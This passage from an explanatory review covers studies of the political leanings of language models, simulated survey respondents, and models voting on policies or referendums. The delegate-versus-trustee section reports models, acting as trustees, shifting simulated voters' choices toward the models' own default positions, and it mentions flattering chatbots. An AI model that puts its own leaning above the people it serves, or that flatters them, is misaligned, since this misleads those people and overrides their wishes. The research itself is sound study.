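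All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early post-trained model from OpenAI, were 65 or over. The raters' ages can't explain the base models' results, because base models haven't been post-trained.

The group each model matched best also varied by topic. The group that best matched a model overall was also its best match on 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives on religion.

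### Telling a model whom to answer as

A poor match matters less if users can correct it by naming the group whose views they want. Santurkar and colleagues tested this steerability with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They told the models about the group in three ways: an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in, a short self-description, or an instruction to answer as a member of the group. For each question, they counted only the best score from the three methods.

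Most of the models improved a little, usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst remained the worst matched. Even these gains overstate how well the models would do in practice, because picking the best of three methods requires knowing the group's real answers. An official who asks a chatbot what widowed people think about a pension reform doesn't have those answers.

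### Comparing countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the questions to one of the company's post-trained models and compared its answers with survey responses from each country.

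Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate it, take the model's spread of answers $P$, the country's spread $R$, and the average of the two, $M$. Then

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i R_i \log_2 \frac{R_i}{M_i}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. The four-option example that scored 0.70 on OpinionQA's measure would score about 0.53 on this one, so scores from the two datasets aren't comparable. This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always picked "a fair amount" would score 0, the same as one that always picked "not at all".

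By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its probabilities were often far more concentrated on one answer than the responses of any population. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

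The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. For the six countries they tried, the answers generally moved towards those of people in that country, but they could overshoot badly. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the question mentioned Russia, so naming the country increased the error from about 30 percentage points to about 43. The model's explanation for the higher figure referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

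Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Its answers in Russian, for example, were still most similar to American, Canadian and some European opinion. This is compatible with the finding of Waight and colleagues that chatbots answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese, because a model can praise the Chinese government more often without getting closer to what Chinese people tell pollsters about marriage, jobs or religion.

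Averaging each country's answers also hides the disagreements within it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses a recent European survey to compare models with social groups inside each country, and asks the models every question 20 times.

### Answers close to random

The poor match with older and widowed people may have little to do with who wrote the training text. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. The models strongly tended to favour the option labelled A. When the researchers averaged the answers over different orders of the options, the base models' answers split almost evenly between the options on every question. Most Americans asked whether they have given birth in the past year say no, but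 these models were about as likely to say yes as no.

A model that answers at random will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 25/25/25/25 across four answers and another splits 70/20/10/0, the model scores 1.00 with the first and 0.63 with the second, although it has learned nothing about either. In the polls behind OpinionQA, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics are the groups closest to an even split within their categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people are the furthest from it. The base models had seemed to match the first set of groups best and the second set worst.

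Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with other prompts and other orders of the options, and they report that the results held. That answers the objection about the letter A but not the one about randomness, since random answers stay random in any order. On the other hand, the census questions are an odd test, because a model has no sex and no health insurance. The larger post-trained models also departed further from an even split, though even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The criticism therefore seems strongest for the base models, and we probably can't infer who wrote their training text from OpinionQA's ranking of the groups they matched best.

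### Wording and forced choice

People's answers to polls depend partly on how the questions are asked. Models can be much more sensitive to this. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that the order of the options had a large effect on the answers of two sizes of Llama 2. Whether a question used "allow" or "forbid" also had a large effect on the smaller model's answers.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass, the 62-statement questionnaire that Feng and colleagues used on their retrained models. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given it to language models, 10 used forced choice, telling the model that it had to pick an option. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT versions tested never picked one,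 and even the most compliant model picked none about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option and found that 63% argued both sides, the kind of reply that forced choice turns into a political position.

The researchers also tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still almost never chose an option. The Llama 2 models followed the milder instructions but stopped complying when the prompt contained threats. Studies that force a choice in different ways may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model's politics.

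Tiny changes to the wording of the question also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across ten versions of the prompt, it contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Both models always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but rewording moved each of them further within it than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the chart.

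Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear position. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the questionnaire to mostly disagreeing in its writing. Mistral did this on 23, and neither model switched the other way. On economic statements, about two-thirds of the changes were towards the right. Both models looked further left in the questionnaire than in their writing. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks that people give them, varying the wording, and limiting each claim to the setting tested.

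### Paraphrases, negations and repeated sampling

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) developed a way to separate a model's stable stances from answers that depend on how the question is worded. Ceron's later corpus study used the same 239 party-choice statements, with similar rewordings and 30 answers to each prompt.

For the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre," the researchers would write three paraphrases, a negation ("The city should not charge cars") and an opposite that avoids "not" ("The city should let cars enter free"). They would also swap the order of the answer labels. A model that supports the charge should agree with the original and the paraphrases and disagree with the negation and the opposite. A model that agrees with everything passes the paraphrase test but fails the negation and opposite tests.

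The researchers used the 30 answers to test whether a stance was more than chance. They calculated a 95% interval for the share of answers in favour, and accepted the stance only if the interval excluded both 45% and 55%. For example, if 24 of the 30 answers support the charge, the interval runs from roughly 66% to 94% and the stance passes, but if only 17 support it, the stance fails.

Six students took the same tests on 50 of the statements. On paraphrases, Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as the students, scoring 0.89 to their 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. On negations, where −1 is a perfect reversal, the students scored −0.69, so they sometimes contradicted themselves, but no model did better than −0.36. The smallest models did no better than random answering on negations and opposites. A test without negations would have missed most of these failures.

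On the statements that passed every test, the larger models' answers favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order. They showed no clear stance on migration. Because the method counts unreliable answers as no stance, a score near zero may mean that a model's answers supported some migration proposals and opposed others, or that they were too unstable to use.

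The base models in this study gave no reliable answers. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites later research that also concluded that surveys can't assess base models, because the models' answers vary too much with the wording. This is another reason to doubt OpinionQA's comparison of base and post-trained models.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models seem to be steadier, though some still change their answers often. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), later extended to 43 models including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, tested models on 92 policy questions in several wordings. For the 33 models that usually took a position, agreement between the wordings averaged about 0.7. The paper describes the models' positions as essentially unaffected by wording. But if support and opposition were equally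 common, 0.7 would mean that about 15% of the answers changed, which is a lot for anyone interested in a particular policy.

Models differ even more in how consistent their answers are across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers in different languages 98% of the time and a Mistral model only 50%. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the point a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. The shift differs by topic, so no language makes a model lean the same way on every issue.

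Researchers still use OpinionQA's data. For instance, *Necessary for What?* (2026) applies part of it to GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. But nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 60 groups on models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest substitute is *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which used 59 Pew questions about the economy. It compared each model with the general public and with six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Each model did two tasks. In one, it answered many times in its own words as a member of the public, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other, it estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average errors converted to OpinionQA's scale, assuming a step of 1 between neighbouring options.

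| Model | Answering as a person | Estimating the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 3 32B, base | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Even split between the options | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Post-training still made the models worse at answering like a varied population, as it had in 2023. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than an even split, and the third did about the same. But post-training usually improved the models' estimates of public opinion, and Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were clearly better than an even split. A chatbot can therefore estimate Americans' opinions fairly well and still not answer as they do. An official who wants to know public opinion should ask the chatbot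 to estimate it rather than treat the chatbot's own answer as a sample.

The even split's score of 0.81 is near the top of the range for the older OpinionQA results, where scores by ideology and income ran from 0.66 to 0.83 across all nine models. The questions were different, but this suggests that many of those models did no better than an even split would have.

Models have become better at answering as members of different groups, but the improvement is uneven. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as in the real poll, while base models made them only about 70% as large. A politician who asks a chatbot to answer as a Republican and then as a Democrat may therefore overestimate how hard it is to compromise.

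In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted how groups in European surveys differ from the national figure. They got the direction right for 79% to 83% of 382 real differences, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A conventional statistical model based on demographic data scored 77%. Knowing the direction of a group's difference is useful, but a model can get the direction right and still be badly wrong about the size.

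Models have more trouble simulating people with a combination of characteristics. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) tested models against 15 Pew polls, using people described by up to three traits, and concluded that models can take account of only one or two traits at a time. A model asked about low-income Catholic Republicans may therefore give the views of Republicans in general. Some of the apparent error might also reflect real changes in opinion since the polls, which Pew took between 2017 and 2021.

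In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 200,000 invented personal descriptions. The largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the Political Compass chart, compared with 14% to 35% for the smallest. Instructions to be right-wing and authoritarian moved every model in the intended direction. The study did not compare the results with real people, so it shows how easily the models' positions shift, but not whether the shifted positions match the views of real people who fit the descriptions.

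*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of Durmus and colleagues' work on countries, using four newer models and 101 questions from the World Values Survey. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to those of the country or language group, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance.

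| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Translation alone still does almost nothing, and asking for a prediction usually works best. But the gains are small. The best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's initial distance of 0.343 by about a fifth. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and the models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy, which matter more for many policy questions. The test may understate the models' knowledge, because it compares a single answer with a whole country's answers. If a country divides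 equally on a yes-or-no question, either answer gets a distance of 0.5.

### Moderate averages

A model can look moderate because its positions are moderate, or because it combines left-wing positions on some subjects with right-wing ones on others. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the second is common. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Its average position would therefore be a poor guide to the advice it might give a police minister.

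One study had each model answer as a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice and a voter, and compared the answers with those of real people in these roles. Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate on the main dimension that divides the parties. Compared with 60,000 voters who had answered 46 policy questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. So whether a model counts as moderate depends partly on whom it is compared with.

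The data on voters give only limited support to the idea that extreme positions cancel out, because most of them were on the left. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were further left than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican's.

The models' answers were also less mixed than the typical voter's on a measure of inconsistency. The researchers coded every conservative answer as 1 and every liberal answer as −1 and calculated the variance, which is $1 - m^2$, where $m$ is the average answer. The score ranges from 0 for someone who always takes the same side to 1 for someone who takes each side equally often. The median voter scored 0.79, which corresponds to giving about 73% of answers on one side. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82% on one side, almost the same as strong partisans.

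OpinionQA's score measures the distance on each question before averaging. Distances are never negative, so opposite leans on different questions can't cancel out. But the score doesn't show the direction of the lean, so a researcher who wants both distance and direction has to report results issue by issue.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that a model can match the public's split on every poll question and still combine the answers wrongly. Suppose half the public supports higher taxes and half supports stricter migration rules, but few people support both. A model that paired these opinions at random would match both splits exactly, but a party relying on it would wrongly conclude that a quarter of voters want both policies.

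### Where a lean came from and whether it reaches the advice

When a model's answers match a group's poll answers, that doesn't show that the group wrote the training text. The model's opinions could have come from that text, from the people who rated answers in post-training, or from news reports about the poll. Pew publishes its results, and recent models may have learned some of them.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested three model families before and after post-training to find the source of the political lean. The base models were mostly near the political centre, while the post-trained versions were close to strong Democrats. The researchers conclude that post-training creates the lean or greatly strengthens it. In Ceron's corpus study, however, the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its training data. A base model that answers almost at random would also land near the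 centre, so a central score is weak evidence that pretraining left no lean. The researchers checked for one version of this problem by reversing the options, and at least 85% of the three base models' answers stayed the same. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option.

A lean in survey answers may not carry over to decisions. Barmettler gave 66 models a 75-question Swiss election questionnaire and then had them vote on real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but in the referendums they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, although their questionnaire answers suggested they would support progressive reforms.

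Aldahoul and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, it moved people's opinions by more than 10 percentage points relative to an ordinary conversation. Without such instructions, they detected no persuasive effect and could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had set in advance as meaningful. The experiment measured persuasion, but an official who signs a recommendation drafted by a chatbot could pass on the chatbot's lean without being persuaded.

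## Models used in place of voters

Good polls are expensive, so some researchers and companies now have a language model answer poll questions in place of the public. They describe a person (a "simulated respondent") to the model, tell it to answer as that person, repeat this with thousands of descriptions, and add up the answers.

The main attraction of simulating voters is the low cost. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars to question 1,000 people for ten minutes, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. An early simulation experiment cost $29. A party could test a dozen versions of a promise in an afternoon, before anyone outside the party had heard of it. A ministry could find confusing questions in a survey before paying to run it with real people. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM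 Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people could also use simulations to refine manipulative messages, or present the results as genuine public opinion.

### From a description to a poll

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method using GPT-3, an early base model from OpenAI. The researchers turned the survey answers of real participants in the American National Election Studies into short first-person texts, one for each person. A text might describe the writer as a white man, a conservative and a strong Republican who goes to church and often discusses politics. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to each main candidate's name.

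The writers of GPT-3's training text don't resemble the electorate, so the researchers used descriptions in the same proportions as in a nationally representative survey. The estimate of public support is then

$$\text{support} = \sum_g s_g \times m_g$$

where $s_g$ is the share of the population that fits description $g$, and $m_g$ is the support the model predicts for people who fit it.

Weighting of this kind corrects for groups that write little online only if the members who do write think like those who don't. If retired people who post about a pension reform are angrier than other retired people, a simulated poll could include the right share of retired people and still overstate their anger.

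The simulated vote shares came fairly close to the real ones.

| Election | Republican share, survey participants | Republican share, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

GPT-3 also matched 85% to 89% of the individual votes. The 2020 result is the most impressive, because the training text ended in 2019. However, the descriptions included party and ideology, so most of the votes could be predicted just by assuming that people vote for their own party. The model matched 97% of strong partisans' votes but only 53% to 62% of the votes of people who leaned towards neither party. Argyle and colleagues correctly point out that such people are hard for anyone to predict, but this still leaves the model most accurate for strong partisans, whose votes few politicians need help predicting.

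In another test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. Traits and opinions that were strongly related among real people were usually strongly related in the simulation too. The team concluded that researchers could use simulated samples to explore ideas about American politics before paying to survey people.

### Close averages and wrong relations

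Five political scientists challenged this conclusion in 2024, after a larger test with ChatGPT. They gave the chatbot descriptions of 7,530 participants from the 2016 and 2020 election surveys and had it answer as each one, rating 16 groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They collected 30 sets of ratings for each person, more than 3.6 million ratings in all.

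Every average over all participants was within a standard deviation of the human average, although that's a lenient standard when people's ratings vary widely. But the averages for groups defined by party and race could be wrong by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, so the simulated public looked more hostile than the real one.

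The simulated ratings also varied too little. The standard deviation of the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was 31.4 among real partisans and 16.1 among simulated ones. A researcher planning a survey from the simulated figures would conclude that 33 partisans were enough to detect a change in this gap since 2012, but based on the real figures, the researcher would need nearly ten times as many.

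Next, the team estimated how each trait, such as age or income, was related to the ratings when the other traits were held constant. The simulated relation differed significantly from the real one in 48% of cases, and it went in the opposite direction in about a third of those, or around 15% of all cases. The results also changed when the team repeated the prompt three months later, after OpenAI had updated the model. A government that ran a simulated poll every quarter could therefore mistake the effect of a model update for a change in public opinion.

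A correct average can hide such errors. In a hypothetical city of 60 homeowners and 40 renters, the council wants to know who supports a cap on rents.

| | Homeowners in favour | Renters in favour | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 24 of 60 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 52% |
| Simulation that exaggerates | 12 of 60 (20%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 52% |
| Simulation that reverses the relation | 36 of 60 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 52% |

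A council that checked only the total would approve both simulations. With the exaggerated one, it would miss the 12 renters who oppose the cap and half of the homeowners who support it. With the other, it would try to persuade the wrong group.

### Why the variation disappears

Post-trained models are bad at giving varied answers on request, even when they can describe the correct distribution of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model correctly described a split of 70% to 30%, but gave the same answer 200 times in a row when asked to draw from that split one answer at a time. If 70% of retired Catholic women oppose a reform, a simulated poll may therefore show that all of them do.

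Adding more simulated respondents doesn't correct a model's errors about the public. A random sample of 10,000 real people has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the same calculation for 10,000 simulated people measures only the randomness in the model's answers, not how closely they match the public's. Having the model estimate the percentages directly usually works better, as Grief-Albert and colleagues found, but the result is one model's estimate rather than a poll.

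The loss of variation can be avoided. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that a software company developed with Colgate-Palmolive. Simulated shoppers commented on products in their own words, and software converted each comment into a spread of ratings by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would, and the spread of ratings was realistic. However, toothpaste is an easier subject than pensions, and Colgate-Palmolive sells the kind of product the method was tested on.

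### New elections, new questions and other countries

Most tests use surveys or elections that the model could have read about in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoided this problem by simulating 14 US Senate races five weeks before the vote. The researchers gave GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, 1,000 voter descriptions per state.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
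|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Much of the error came from a lean that affected every state. Without that lean, the errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, the difference isn't decisive, and Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations perform poorly. But real data also helped the simulation, because the researchers had adjusted their descriptions to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification. A government that stopped paying for real surveys would eventually lose the data that simulations like this one depend on.

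The method suits elections because Americans write so much about them. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. Even on a well-known question, a simulation can be inaccurate for subgroups. In an earlier experiment, described in Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the error on Trump's approval was around 4 points for the whole public but averaged more than 10 for subgroups.

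This is awkward for policy advice because a minister can already look up the president's approval rating, and is more likely to want a simulation for a proposal that no pollster has asked about. The model then has to guess from what it has learned about similar proposals and about the kinds of people it is told to simulate.

Researchers at the Pew Research Center also reached a negative result in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. In Verasight's Senate test, by contrast, the simulation usually got the direction of group differences right but made them too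 small. One possible reason is that Verasight recorded a probability for each voter instead of a single answer. The errors in the Senate test were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that simulated national averages for a European survey had almost no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding each simulated person's country to their description raised the correlation to 0.52, which still explains only about a quarter of the variation between countries on a typical question. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of using GPT-5.4 to simulate samples of a seldom-studied national population. The fast method was at least as accurate, but samples from both methods differed meaningfully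 from real people.

Some researchers give the model much more information about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two such projects. One used interviews with more than 1,000 people, and the other used over 500 survey answers from each of more than 2,000 people. In the survey project, the simulated people matched the real ones' answers 72% of the time on questions the model hadn't seen. The real people repeated their own answers only about 82% of the time, so the researchers divided the first rate by the second and got 88%. The interview project reached 85% on a similar measure.

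Those scores are high, but the survey project reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the researchers tested. An effect here is a change in people's answers when the researchers change something, such as the wording of a question. A model might therefore correctly predict that a voter opposes a fuel tax but predict poorly whether a rebate would change the voter's mind. The political scientists who tested ChatGPT suggest that further training on survey data might correct some of these errors, but they doubt that a fix for one country or subject would work for another.

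Simulation therefore seems useful for testing survey questions and for estimating well-known partisan opinions that researchers can check against real surveys. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) see more promise in combining models with traditional polling than in replacing it. Simulation is least trustworthy for new proposals and for people who write little online, because researchers have few real answers to check it against.

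### Voting as a delegate or a trustee

Even a perfect simulation of voters would not settle how a government should use the result. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who votes for what he or she thinks is best for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models vote both ways. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two smaller ones from the same companies.

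GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. The models then voted on ten contested policies, in areas such as immigration and pensions, and on five subjects where experts largely agree: vaccination, fluoride in water, genetically modified food, free trade and carbon emissions. Each policy also had a version with the wording reversed. Other researchers use invented voters to test which party a chatbot recommends, including in Japan.

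As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how much the person would benefit in the short and long term if the policy passed, and if it failed. The researchers combined the scores for each outcome:

$$\text{benefit} = (1-w) \times \text{short-term score} + w \times \text{long-term score}$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome with the greater benefit gets the vote. In a variation, the model scored six five-year periods, and the researchers varied the weight given to later periods.

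One imaginary voter, Maria, was a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored the benefits of passing the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and the benefits of rejecting it at 75 and 50. The combined benefits are $55 + 15w$ and $75 - 25w$, where $w$ is the weight that somebody other than Maria has chosen for the long term. Her vote changes to yes once $w$ is above 0.5, even though her biography stays the same.

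To find each model's own leaning, the researchers also asked it, without any biography, whether each policy would benefit society. On the contested policies, these default answers were mostly liberal. GPT-4o's delegate votes matched its default answers 63% of the time, and its trustee votes, when weighted to the long term, matched 83%. For the other three models, the match rate also rose from delegate to trustee votes, by 11 to 15 percentage points.

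The table shows support for six policies, averaged over the four models and calculated from the paper's results. For the reversed wording, a vote against the statement counts as support for the policy.

| Policy | Delegate | Trustee | Delegate, reversed wording | Trustee, reversed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 65% | 99% | 65% | 83% |
| More immigration | 59% | 92% | 70% | 88% |
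| Housing for homeless people | 66% | 95% | 65% | 77% |
| Mandatory sex education | 68% | 93% | 61% | 66% |
| Eating less meat | 65% | 96% | 37% | 38% |
| Limits on carbon emissions | 75% | over 99% | 75% | 95% |

Support for more immigration and universal healthcare rose in both the original and reversed wordings, so those shifts are fairly convincing. On sex education and meat, most of the shift disappeared when the wording was reversed. The trustee models seem to have found benefits in almost any proposal. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini cast 97% of its votes for higher tariffs when the proposal was to raise them, and 100% for low tariffs when the proposal was reversed. Some of the apparent political lean is therefore a tendency to vote yes.

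### Whose votes changed

Nearly all of the overall shift came from Republican voters. On contested policies, their delegate votes matched the model's default 19% of the time, and their trustee votes did so 62% of the time. Agreement rose from 78% to 81% among independents and fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% among people earning less than $50,000 and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

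Fulay and colleagues interpret this as the model's own leaning influencing its vote when it judges what is good for someone. That is plausible, but the delegate votes are a doubtful baseline because they come from simulated respondents, and simulations often exaggerate the differences between parties. If real Republicans would agree with the defaults more than 19% of the time, the shift away from their actual wishes is smaller than it looks.

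A low-income voter might also benefit from a universal pension, in which case the trustee's vote could be right for that person. The experiment can't distinguish good judgement from bias, because nobody knows the imaginary voters' true interests. In a few cases, trustee votes moved away from the default. For example, Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but it voted for one more often as a trustee than as a delegate.

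On subjects where experts agree, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts' view, and Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. The models' defaults also mostly matched expert opinion on these subjects, so the same tendency can look like wisdom on carbon emissions and like bias on immigration.

### Whether advice should mirror opinion

The case for representatives using their own judgement is older than AI. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Most people don't have time to study water fluoridation, and an adviser who only repeats their first reaction ignores what experts have learned. Fulay and colleagues compare such an adviser to a chatbot that flatters its users instead of giving them accurate information.

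However, voters can't remove a language model whose judgement they dislike, as they can a representative. If many officials consult models from the same few companies, the leanings of those models could influence decisions everywhere. The experiment suggests that this influence would be uneven, because the votes of Republicans and people on low incomes would change most. People who already agree with the model would lose little if it acted as their trustee.

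An adviser that mirrors public opinion first has to know what that opinion is, and a simulated poll is least accurate for some of the same people a trustee would overrule. Pew Research Center adds that asking real people about their views is a core purpose of polling, however well AI learns to imitate them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that legitimacy often depends on giving a voice to the people a decision affects most. A disabled person who answers a consultation can raise a problem that officials had not considered and complain when they ignore it, which a simulated respondent cannot do on anyone's behalf.

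An adviser can also separate public opinion from judgement. For the road charge in the first section, a model could tell the mayor what residents think, according to a real survey, and separately what the charge would probably do. If the model then recommends a decision, it should state how it weighed the two, so the mayor can reject its weighting without rejecting the facts.

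## Models set to work on budgets, bills and economic policy

Most of the evidence about models' politics comes from questionnaires, but officials need help with particular decisions. A mayor considering a road charge, for example, has to weigh revenue and reduced traffic against the cost to drivers. A model's response to the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre" may not predict how its advice would balance these effects. Several researchers have therefore tested models on tasks closer to a government's own, such as voting on motions or dividing a budget.

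### Why a quiz may not predict advice

A model taking a quiz can support higher pensions, lower taxes and less public debt in three separate answers, but it would struggle to fit all three into one budget. A bill also contains details that a quiz leaves out, such as who pays and what happens to people who already receive a benefit, so a model may favour the bill's aim and still reject its terms.

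The quiz score may also be unreliable, as Röttger and colleagues found when they reworded the Political Compass. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with eight open models in 14 languages. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that further training on politically neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, shifted the scores about as much as training on political text. The test is therefore probably measuring something other than politics.

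Even a real political lean may have little effect on some tasks. When the models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* judged whether texts were hateful, changing their political persona moved their estimates by at most 0.13 standard deviations. In writing tasks, one-sided responses may not reflect a lean. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini's responses were most one-sided when users wanted help with writing, but if a user asks for a speech against a tax, a one-sided speech shows only that the model followed the request.

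Barmettler's Swiss study makes the most direct comparison between a quiz and real decisions. The models read the government's summaries of 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, then voted yes or no. Eight models gave enough answers to analyse. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower in these votes than on the quiz, while their agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. A model's position on the quiz did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right in the referendums (correlation −0.25). But with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere between roughly −0.8 and 0.5, so the quiz may still have some predictive value.

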